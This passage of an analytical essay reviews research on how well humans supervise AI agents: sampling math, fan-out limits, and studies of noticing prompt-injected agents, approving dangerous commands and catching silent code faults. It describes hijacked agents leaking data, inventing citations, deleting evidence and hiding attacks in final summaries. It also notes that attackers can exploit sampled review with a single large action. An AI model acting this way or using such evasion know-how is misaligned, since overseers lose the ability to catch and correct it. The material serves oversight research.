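If a reviewer checks 10% of actions and recognises half of the harmful ones she checks, and the agent takes five harmful actions, her chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. That chance reaches 50% at 14 harmful actions and 95% at 59. Sampling therefore works reasonably well for finding a leak that goes on for weeks, but it would catch a single fraudulent transfer only 5% of the time. An attacker who knows this will prefer one large transfer to five small ones.

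The independence assumption often fails, usually to her disadvantage. Suppose she samples whole runs instead of separate actions, and all five harmful actions are in the same run. She has a 10% chance of picking that run, so even with five separate chances to recognise the problem once she does, her overall chance of catching it is just under 10%. Her misses may also be related. If the agent sends five near-identical emails to a plausible address, someone fooled by one will probably be fooled by all of them. In the extreme case, she either recognises this kind of attack every time or never does. Her chance of catching at least one of five actions is then about 20% if she samples actions separately, and it can't exceed 50% however many actions there are.

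The reviewer also has to choose between checking a few actions carefully and many quickly. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each extra minute of review finds fewer errors than the one before, and some errors escape any amount of review. Suppose a 20-second check catches 50% of harmful actions, and even the longest check catches only 80%. On the model's curve, a 10-second check would catch 31%. With the same total time, she could then check 20% of actions instead of 10%, and her chance of catching at least one of five harmful actions would rise from 23% to 27%. The curve stops applying below some minimum time, because a check is worth very little until she has remembered what the agent was supposed to be doing. She therefore can't keep improving her chances by checking more actions more briefly, as the model implies. Quick checks may also produce more false alarms, which the model leaves out.

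A reviewer may catch one harmful action only after others have gone through. If she checks 10% of an agent's actions and recognizes 50% of the harmful ones she checks, the first harmful action she catches is, on average, the twentieth, so 19 have already gone through. That may be acceptable if each action leaks only a little, but not if any one of them could have emptied an account.

### How many agents one person can run

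Robotics researchers worked on a version of this problem more than twenty years ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined a robot's neglect time as how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. They called the number of robots that one person can run at once the "fan-out":

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

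If an agent needs 20 seconds of attention and can then work alone for 60, one person can run four. While she deals with one, the other three are working. (Strictly, Olsen and Goodrich used "interaction effort", because much of the interaction happens in the user's head, where nobody can time it.)

The formula tends to overestimate how many agents one person can supervise. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by letting simulated robots run until they got stuck, which gave estimates that were much too high. Real users stepped in earlier, because they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to solve a small problem itself. Olsen and Wood also divided interaction time into four parts: checking which robot needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Checking and recalling should take longer as the number of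 robots grows. If each additional agent adds 5 seconds to every interaction in the example, the fan-out falls from four to three.

The number of robots one operator can handle varies widely with the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight in Olsen and Wood's simulations. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a figure of 2.3 for a robot that could plan and 1.7 for one that couldn't, in a remote search-and-rescue task.

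Putting the coding-agent figures into the formula gives a similar range. If a developer spends 1.4 minutes on each interaction, the fan-out is about 4 for an average request of 4.3 minutes and about 1.5 for a typical one of 38 seconds. This estimate is rough because developers spent some of those 1.4 minutes on other things, such as getting coffee. But when Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers who regularly ran several agents, eight of them usually ran three at once. The interviewees most often missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response.

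Long and colleagues then built a dashboard to make this easier, with a shared plan, automatic logs and an alert when an agent needed attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard they ran 3.25 agents at their busiest instead of 2.31, though its default plan used three agents, which may explain part of the increase. They also completed tasks 63% faster. Their rating of how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2 out of 7. Their sense of control rose from 3.9 to 4.3, which was not statistically significant, and their success in redirecting an agent barely changed. One participant described "a tendency to just keep going forward" without inspecting the work. The experiment is good evidence that a dashboard raises output, but it did not require participants to review the code or test whether they could spot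 a fault, so it provides no evidence that a dashboard helps people catch a hijacked agent.

The fan-out formula has the same gap, because neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich warned that a robot can close in on its target quickly while wandering into a dead end. A hijacked agent is a worse case because it may keep producing good work throughout. A supervisor concerned with output can leave it alone for minutes. If she wants to prevent an instant deletion, she has to measure neglect time as the time until irreversible harm, which is perhaps five seconds. With a 20-second check, the fan-out is then 1.25, so a person who can manage four agents for output can protect the company from only one.

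### Slower agents, batches and plans

The most direct way to balance the queue is to cut arrivals from 30 actions a minute to 3, which is equivalent to switching off about eleven of the dozen average agents above. Slowing an agent limits harm that accumulates. At a tenth of the speed, the leak would release 240 records in 48 hours instead of 2,400. Slowing the agent doesn't reduce the damage from a single deletion unless the delay falls between when the command appears and when it runs. A one-minute pause at that point would give the supervisor about 65 seconds to respond instead of about 5, provided that something alerts her.

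*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When a reviewer's load exceeds that limit, the system has to add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Software would handle low-risk, reversible actions and leave the rest to people.

The table compares ways of reviewing a 200-action task. It assumes that a reviewer spends 12 seconds of each 20-second check recalling the task and 8 reading the action, and that reviewing a plan takes 5 minutes.

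| Method | Supervisor's time | What gets past her even if she is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Check every action separately | 67 minutes | Harm that no single action reveals |
| Check in batches of 20 | 29 minutes | Harm done before a batch reaches her |
| Check only the 10 riskiest | 3 minutes | Harm in the other 190 |
| Approve the plan once | 5 minutes | Instructions the agent reads afterwards |

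Batching saves a reviewer time because she recalls the task only once for each batch. It also lets her see patterns she couldn't see by reviewing requests one at a time, such as 20 messages to the same unfamiliar address. But an agent usually needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. In Zhu and colleagues' recordings, an average step contained 1.2 tool calls, so there was rarely a batch to approve in advance. Most batches would have to consist of actions that had already run or requests from several agents, and reviewing several agents' requests would require her to recall several tasks.

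Reviewing only the riskiest actions saves the most time, but the person or software selecting them can miss harmful ones. If the actions that software selects include 80% of the harmful ones, a supervisor who detects half of the harmful actions she reviews catches 40% of them overall. Better training for her can't raise that overall rate above 80%.

Approving a plan takes a reviewer very little time, even for a long task, and saves more time the longer the agent runs. Approval is more useful if software then compares each action with the plan and asks the reviewer about any that depart from it. If 10 of the 200 actions do, she spends 5 minutes on the plan and about 3 on the questions. This check would still miss the recruiting attack, which stays within the plan.

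## Experiments on noticing a manipulated agent

The earlier calculation assumed that the supervisor caught 90% of hijacked actions, a rate chosen only for illustration. Measured rates are much lower. Li and colleagues had 303 people work with manipulated agents without telling them the agents were manipulated. When the only warning was a notice at the start, people reported something odd in 8.6% of tasks.

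### Nine tasks, all manipulated

Li and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Almost nine in ten had a degree, 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs, and 87% used language models frequently or every day. In a session of about 40 minutes, each person answered a survey about AI, watched a tutorial that encouraged them to concentrate on the work, and did three tasks with three different agents.

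There were nine tasks in all. Four used the attacks described earlier, on the recruiting, coding, ride-booking and mail agents. In the other five:

- Hidden text in a job advert made an agent write "Universität" for "University" in cover letters.
- A tampered depression questionnaire made a medical agent report a dangerously high score for a patient who was not severely depressed.
- A comment in a job candidate's code skewed an agent's assessment of that code.
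- A web page made a search agent stop searching and invent its citations.
- A secretary agent copied a patient's recent heart surgery from a medical appointment into a flight booking. This one needed no outside attacker.

In trial runs, the manipulations worked 98.9% of the time on GPT-4o, the model behind the agents, so nearly every participant had a successful attack to notice. GPT-4o is an old model now, but that matters little because the experiment measures what people notice once an attack has worked.

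Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. Some got a single notice at the start. Others had a small icon and reminder beside every reply. For the rest, an alert interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious, and it stayed until the participant acknowledged it.

Li and colleagues then asked whether participants had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants noticed something in 8.6% of tasks with the notice, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. By a stricter measure, they correctly described how the attack worked in 2.7% of tasks with the notice and 17.2% with the alert.

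Li and colleagues present these figures as percentages of participants, but the arithmetic is correct only if they are percentages of tasks. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something at least once in their three tasks.

### Why people missed the attacks

Li and colleagues found six patterns in participants' comments. The most basic was that people were absorbed in the task. One IT professional missed the risk alerts because he was "more focused on solving problems", and only 24% of the people who got the opening notice confirmed having seen it. Some participants checked the first few results and trusted the rest. Some knew about the security risk but found the agent too useful to worry. Others assumed that an agent that did good work must also be safe. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. And some relaxed as the results kept looking fine, including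 a teacher who had previously thought AI needed double or triple checking.

According to Li and colleagues, these habits reinforce one another: an impressive first result leads to less checking, and eventually to complete reliance. The comments come from different people, so they are evidence that each habit exists but not that one leads to the next. Forty minutes with three different agents is also a short time to observe anyone becoming less cautious.

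Some of the misses don't need a psychological explanation, because there was little to see. Anyone who reads the letter can see "Universität", but the manipulated ranking of candidates looks like any other until someone opens the winning CV, and the mail agent deleted the evidence.

Li and colleagues also argue that people recognise risky tasks but fail to act on that knowledge. Participants rated the medical attack the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. The timing of the severity question weakens this argument. In the sample questionnaire, which is for the cover-letter task, that question begins by telling participants about the manipulation. If the medical questionnaire did the same, participants gave the high rating just after being told of the attack, so the rating doesn't show what they suspected while working.

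People with high confidence in their ability to spot AI problems did no better than people with low confidence, noticing something in 8.0% of tasks compared with 8.9%. People who trusted the output least during the task noticed something in 23.2% of tasks, compared with 7.0% for the rest. But they rated their trust after seeing the output, so noticing something odd may have lowered their trust, rather than low trust helping them notice it. Trust measured before the session avoids that problem, but the results conflict. In one comparison, people who noticed an attack had started out slightly less trusting (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5). In another, starting trust made no difference. Previous bad experience with AI predicted noticing in both comparisons, though the effect was modest. People who had heard of or met such problems, or weren't sure, noticed something in 9.5% of tasks, compared with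 5.0% for everyone else.

### When an alert helps

The interrupting alert worked far better in some tasks than in others.

| Task | Noticed with the notice | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search with invented citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter with an odd spelling | 6.3% | 40% |
| Ride comparison with an inflated fare | 7.9% | 15% |
| Mail agent that leaked personal details | 9.3% | 15% |

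Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A user who stops to reread a cover letter can find a German word in seconds. To find the false fare, she would have to get the competitor's real price from a source other than the agent. If an alert gives her no easy way to check, she can only guess whether the agent has been manipulated.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because the tasks differed in many ways besides the effort of checking. If the alert group's 60 people were split evenly among the tasks, only about 20 did each one, and the difference between 15% and 40% is five people.

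Even the 25% average is a poor result for the supervisors. The alert was supposed to interrupt them whenever the output looked suspicious, so software had already done much of the detecting. People in this group still reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks.

Some people who missed the attacks trusted AI more afterward, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. One said the alert had improved "my overall sense of safety". In the alert group, people who noticed nothing also rated the session as more pleasant than those who noticed something (4.59 out of 5 against 3.96). Feeling safer with an alert is reasonable, but it becomes a problem if people stop watching for attacks themselves, since a new kind of attack may not trigger the alert.

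Alerts may still help people in ways that asking what they noticed doesn't measure. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a manipulative chatbot, which used tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand. Unlike Li and colleagues, they included a group that got no warnings. Four-fifths of all participants flagged none of the manipulative replies, and warnings made no clear difference to how much people noticed. But people warned at the moment of manipulation followed the chatbot's steer 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people without warnings.

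Neither making people write a response to each warning nor briefing them on the tactics beforehand brought a clear benefit, though with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The chatbot's manipulation was also visible in the conversation, which is often not true of a hijacked agent. Still, the experiment suggests that a well-timed warning can make people act more carefully even when they can't say what is wrong.

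### How solid the percentages are

Every task in Li and colleagues' experiment contained a manipulation, so nobody could raise a false alarm, and a participant who answered "unsure" every time would have scored 100%. In signal detection theory terms, the rise from 8.6% to 25% could come from greater suspicion rather than a better ability to tell a manipulated agent from a normal one. The stricter measure also rose, and it is harder to satisfy just by being suspicious. But an alert that points to a suspicious output may also give people part of the answer.

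The questionnaires could also have inflated the rates. If they all followed the sample questionnaire, participants learned about one attack before answering questions about the next, and by the third task they had good reason to say that something had seemed odd. The rates could also be too high for a real office, where manipulation is rare and people tend to miss rare things. But they could be too low, because participants had no money or job at stake, and a manager who knows her company might spot a strange recommendation that a stranger would accept.

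Li and colleagues describe random assignment to three groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Only the second set fits the reported percentages. At three tasks per person, it gives 47 of 549 tasks (8.6%) for the notice, 36 of 180 (20%) for the reminder and 45 of 180 (25%) for the alert. It is unclear why the sizes differ. If people weren't assigned to the second set of groups at random, differences between the people could explain some of the difference between warnings.

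Finally, the two outcomes are about what people said. Someone who found the ranking odd may have hired the candidate anyway.

### Do experts do worse?

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which people with advanced IT or coding skills noticed fewer attacks than others did. They attribute this to experts judging the quality of an agent's work and taking the process behind it for granted.

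The gap between experts and everyone else is small. With the three kinds of warning added together, experts noticed something in 44 of 357 tasks (12%) and the others did in 84 of 552 (15%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The gap looks larger for the coding agent that recommended a malicious package, which no expert noticed and 8.1% of the others did, but 8.1% is probably 3 people out of 37. Li and colleagues also reserved the coding tasks for people with relevant backgrounds, so the "general users" there may have known a good deal about code.

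Technical knowledge gave no visible advantage in these figures. Li and colleagues defined expertise by technical skill, so the results don't show whether recruiters would do better at judging a recruiting agent, or doctors a medical one.

### Learning from a simulated attack

Li and colleagues think people could learn to supervise agents in a "security flight simulator", where they would face realistic attacks and could make mistakes safely. As evidence, they report that over 90% of people who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious with agents in future.

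That figure covers only people in the reminder and alert groups who had already noticed a problem, the people who least needed the lesson. Those who noticed nothing were much less likely to promise caution. No comparison group used the agents without attacks, so some participants might have promised the same after any session that ended with questions about AI safety. Nobody tested the participants again later, and a promise of more caution doesn't show that anyone got better at telling hijacked agents from normal ones.

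The idea is reasonable, and 84.5% of participants said they would probably recommend the experience to others. A proper test would randomly assign people to simulated attacks or ordinary practice, then give both groups a mix of clean and manipulated tasks some weeks later and count hits and false alarms.

### Watching an agent on deceptive websites

Most participants in the experiments above judged a finished answer, but those in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) could follow the agent as it worked. The researchers built 16 websites resembling shops, social networks and video services, each with one deceptive design, such as a consent box ticked in advance or an extra item slipped into the shopping basket. These designs were meant to mislead any user, human or machine, and nobody had hijacked the agent itself.

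Twenty-two people each worked on sixteen tasks, doing eight alone and supervising OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight. They did not know that the study was about deception. When supervising, they watched a recording of Operator at work next to its written plan. They could pause it, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task if they disagreed.

In Tang and colleagues' detailed results, people avoided the deception more often when supervising in ten of the 16 tasks, and less often in two. In the remaining four, everyone avoided it either way. On average, avoidance rose from 72% to 85%. These results are less favourable than the paper's statement that supervision helped in 14 tasks.

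| Deceptive design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of the other eleven | 90% | 98% |

When Tang and colleagues first ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided eleven of the designs by itself and stopped to ask the user for confirmation on the five listed separately. So the supervised agent did worst on the tasks where it asked a person to decide. Tang and colleagues observed that people almost always examined and confirmed the agent's action when it asked them to.

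Part of the average improvement is due to Operator itself, because the experiment compared people working alone with people watching a fairly careful agent. Another part came from people who stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. The experiment counted this as avoiding the deception, but every website was deceptive, so we can't tell how much harmless work the same people would have stopped. The percentage for each design also comes from only ten to twelve people.

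Although people avoided more deception when supervising than when working alone, they more often said they had noticed none (66% of tasks versus 59%). Supervising narrowed their attention to whatever the agent was doing. One participant said of the product that Operator chose, "I did not even see other ones."

Eight participants described switching between the written plan and the screen, and often missing actions because the screen changed quickly. This happened even though they had a pause button and browser agents are slow compared with agents that write code. Thirteen said they had to work out for themselves why the agent had made a choice, which used up attention they could have spent on the website. Many were happy to let the agent fill in forms but disliked it choosing a product without asking. One suggested that it offer its top three products and let the user decide.

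### What a hijacked agent reports

A supervisor who doesn't watch the run usually relies on the agent's final message. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attackers generally had to keep this message from revealing the attack. When an agent carried out the harmful action, its message met the competition's concealment criteria 24% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 53% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most other models fell in between.

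Users would not necessarily catch the rest. The AI model that judged the messages had a description of the scenario and a list of what to look for, and a user who asked for a summary of urgent emails has neither. Some scenarios also required the message to actively mislead the user, so a message could fail the criteria without containing a useful clue.

The attackers tried hard to conceal their actions, so less determined attacks would probably leave more traces. Models that are harder to hijack aren't always more likely to reveal it when they are hijacked. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than the older Nova 1 Premier, but when it carried out the harmful action, its message met the criteria for concealment more often (38% vs. 33%).

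There is very little evidence on how often newer models tell the user that they have been hijacked, partly because they are so seldom hijacked. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) tried 43 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and only one succeeded, which is too few to estimate a rate. An agent could leave an attack out of its summary even if it isn't told to hide it, because the attack wasn't part of the user's task. A supervisor who wants to know whether an agent has emailed a stranger therefore needs a record that the agent can't edit, such as the mail server's log.

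## Experiments on catching dangerous commands and hidden faults

A mail server's log shows a supervisor what an agent sent only after the email has gone. Step approval shows her each action before it runs, which should give her a better chance of stopping a harmful one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it.

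### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study, and they worked in a workspace that existed only for that purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

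Anthropic also ran the same commands through the automatic check in Claude Code, which allows or blocks each action before it runs. The check blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
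| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having these testers review the commands that the software check allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed. They refused 6, and a number that low would occur by chance less than one time in 100. Some commands probably looked harmless to both the people and the software.

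People also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster than most from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers there were at each stage or how it chose when to make the swap.

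### Which way the figures could be wrong

The testers had nothing of their own at stake. Any who realised the workspace was artificial could approve a command that they would have a strong reason to refuse if it would wipe their own project. If some did, the 13.6% would be too low for real work.

Other features of the test would make the catch rate too high. People tend to be careful when they know they are being evaluated. The command was clearly dangerous, while a real attacker would try to make it look routine. Every session also contained a dangerous command, whereas a supervisor at work might approve thousands of harmless requests between hijacked actions.

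Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the result when it announced that the automatic check would become the default for most subscribers, a decision the result supports. The vendor recorded the approvals, so Anthropic's interest raises more doubt about the test's design than about the count. If the dangerous commands resembled those that Anthropic had built the check to block, the 89% figure would overstate the check's performance. A command that appears without context also clashes with the user's request, which makes it easier to block than one that a hijacker has fitted to the task.

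I expect these biases to change the numbers without reversing the result. Even if low stakes had cut the testers' hit rate to a third of its normal level, their normal rate would be only 41%. To match the check, people would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as they did. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approvals are a poor safeguard. But he notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting prompt injection.

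Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The advice is compatible with the result, since someone examining one important change is in a different position from a tester on her fiftieth prompt. But the experiment provides no evidence that the reviewer would do better than the tester.

More importantly, Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate from this test for either people or the check. Ordinary users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, a rough estimate of their d′ is 0.8, compared with 2.9 for the imaginary supervisor who caught 90% of hijacked actions.

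An independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had a very different result. It asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action refused about 60% of the overreaching ones. In another group, an AI model reviewed each action and blocked about 54% of the overreaching ones.

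People did at least as well as software here, and more than four times as well as Anthropic's testers. The most obvious reason is the base rate, since 39% of the actions were bad. Yan's participants had also just practised on eight examples. The software was different too, and actions such as reading private messages without being asked are harder to classify than destructive commands. Anthropic's 89% and 13.6% come from only one check and one set of commands, so the gap between people and software could be much smaller elsewhere.

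### Why five chances are worth less than they seem

A low hit rate might be tolerable if an attack needed several dangerous commands. Suppose it needs five, and the supervisor has an independent 13.6% chance of refusing each one. Then

chance of refusing at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.136)⁵ = 52%

The calculation assumes that her chance is the same at every prompt and that the outcomes are independent. Fatigue undermines both assumptions. Five chances would give 61% at the rate for people early in a session (17%), but only 23% at the rate after 50 prompts (5%). Fatigue also lasts from one prompt to the next, so someone who approves the third command without reading it will probably approve the fourth the same way.

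If 13.6% of supervisors read every prompt and everyone else reads none, supervisors are no more likely to catch the problem with five chances than with one. The real detection rate over five chances is probably between 13.6% and 52%, but Anthropic's experiment can't narrow that range because each tester had only one chance.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) extends the argument by comparing two systems that refer risky-looking actions to a person, one five times a day and the other 500. The reviewer who gets 500 requests sees more of what the agent does, but by the three-hundredth harmless one she is approving by habit, and she approves the dangerous one too. Each unnecessary prompt uses up attention she needs later, so the safest number of prompts is lower than the maximum.

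In Yan's experiment, fewer prompts did not bring more careful answers. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11. This group let through about 60% of the overreach, compared with 40% for people who had to approve each action. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The result doesn't refute the argument about attention, because 18 prompts are probably too few to exhaust anyone and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts.

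### Faults that pass the tests

A permission prompt shows the supervisor the dangerous command, but when an agent hands over finished work, she has to find the fault herself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it with their own examples or question the agent. They had to get the code through automatic tests before submitting it, and were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

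For each person, the agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, the code failed the tests, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a silent fault that the tests missed. In one task, for example, the code was supposed to total members' charges and refunds, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

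Participants found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% for one fault to 75% for another, so the average depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. A hijacked coding agent could leave the same kind of fault, though these tasks involved no attack.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, so laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. The table tracks them through the two rounds of the experiment.

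| What participants did | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the fault | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it after these steps | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 |

Participants most often failed because they checked the wrong thing. Many reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't see what it meant.

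People who missed a fault seldom suspected it. Participants rated how confident they were that they had met all the requirements, and 34 of the 43 ratings given after a miss (79%) were a 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 after a miss and 4.30 after a catch, so a manager would learn almost nothing by asking an employee "Are you sure?"

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost a point higher on the task where they caught the fault. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding the fault may have made them think they had been more thorough. People also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

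Dissanayake and colleagues also used smart glasses and a watch to look for physical signs of careful checking. Eye movements and heart rate gave no reliable signal. Pauses were more useful, because people who fixed the fault spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. An employer who measures supervision by clicks and keystrokes could easily reward people who miss faults.

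### After a visible failure

In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". The experiment gave some support to the idea that seeing an AI fail makes people more alert. When a silent fault came immediately after a task that had visibly failed, people fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%).

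If the effect is real, it is a problem for people who supervise reliable agents. Visible failures would be rare and one success would be enough to make supervisors less vigilant, so they would spend nearly all their time at the lower rate.

The evidence is thin, though. Only six people produced the 11 results, and some faults were much harder than others, although a statistical adjustment for difficulty did not remove the difference. Overall, people fixed 39% of silent faults that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after. The published counts are slightly inconsistent, because 40% implies 14 fixes after a failure but the two groups add up to 13. One more fix in the smaller group, which had 11 tasks, would double its rate to 18%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

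The improvement between rounds was measured in more people. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent faults (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Between rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions, so those who had missed a fault learned about it.

Every participant got feedback, so there was no control group to show whether feedback trains people to supervise agents. Practice with the tasks could explain the rise equally well, and so could suspicion. One participant said the results made him or her think "there might be a trap in the questions". The second round also repeated each person's order of correct, silently faulty and visibly faulty tasks, so an observant participant could have guessed which tasks were faulty.

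The table above suggests that suspicion isn't the whole explanation. People were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but they interpreted the results better. Of those who produced evidence of the fault, 11 of 15 recognised it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The published results don't include how often people "corrected" code that was already right, which would also help separate skill from suspicion. Confidence hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

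### Do experts catch more?

In this experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. This result seems to contradict the "expert's paradox" of Li and colleagues, who concluded that technical experts are worse than others at noticing a manipulated agent.

| Comparison | Task | Less expert group | More expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python skill, in Dissanayake and colleagues | Fix a silent fault in code | 17% | 57% |
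| Technical expertise, in Li and colleagues | Notice a manipulated agent | 15% | 12% |
| Level of education, in Li and colleagues | Notice a manipulated agent | 10.7% | 4.6% |

None of these comparisons is strong. The study had only six beginners, who fixed two faults, and seven advanced programmers, who fixed eight. The three-percentage-point gap between technical experts and others could easily be due to chance, although it was in the same direction under all three kinds of warning.

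The education result is the best statistical support for the paradox. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed fewer attacks than people with less education, a gap that Li and colleagues calculate would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0028). But their calculation appears to count each person's three tasks as if they came from three different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. They also tested ten characteristics, which made it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance. And a degree may not reflect relevant expertise, since a doctorate in history doesn't help someone recognize a forged software guide.

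Even taken at face value, the results are about different skills. Knowing Python lets someone see that a program ignores refunds, but it doesn't help them detect an inflated taxi fare or a false depression score, which were among the attacks that Li and colleagues used. The malicious software package is the hardest case to explain this way, because none of their technical experts noticed it. But good programmers are no better than bad ones at recognizing a malicious package with a convincing name unless they look it up.

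Expertise also helps only when people use it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without close review. They may know what a dangerous command looks like and still let one through. The caption to Anthropic's chart, which Willison quotes, describes the testers as "paid developers", and 86% of them approved the command. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists likewise missed more cancers when cancers were rare.

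I think knowledge of the work raises d′ when the expert examines the work and is familiar with that kind of fault. Familiarity with agents is a poor substitute. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of AI agents were no more thorough and fixed no more faults than people with less. An employer choosing someone to review an agent's accounts should therefore prefer an accountant to someone experienced with agents.

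### A clearer display

A better display might help if people overlook faults because the record of the agent's work is too long. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a browser agent that shows its plan, a written account of each action and screenshots.

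The researchers first watched people run three tasks at once with the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the actual one. Three people noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. The display contained plenty of information, but most participants found it long and repetitive.

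The researchers then made three shorter displays and asked people whether an agent's finished answer was correct. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people caught 39% of wrong answers. With a short text linked to screenshots, they caught 52%. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, they caught 65% but took the longest. Each display came with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the tasks were.

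When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent carried out each one, so the hijacked recruiting agent's flowchart would look perfect.

For the final study, the researchers made a new display that combined the checklist with the full record and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. Average confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 7.

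The published averages are enough to work out where those two judgements came from. People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, but they rejected 2 of 24 correct answers with the old display and none with the new one.

The new display did save time, as people who caught an error took about 230 seconds with it instead of 271. But confidence rose most among people who had accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8. The researchers had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. They suspect these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

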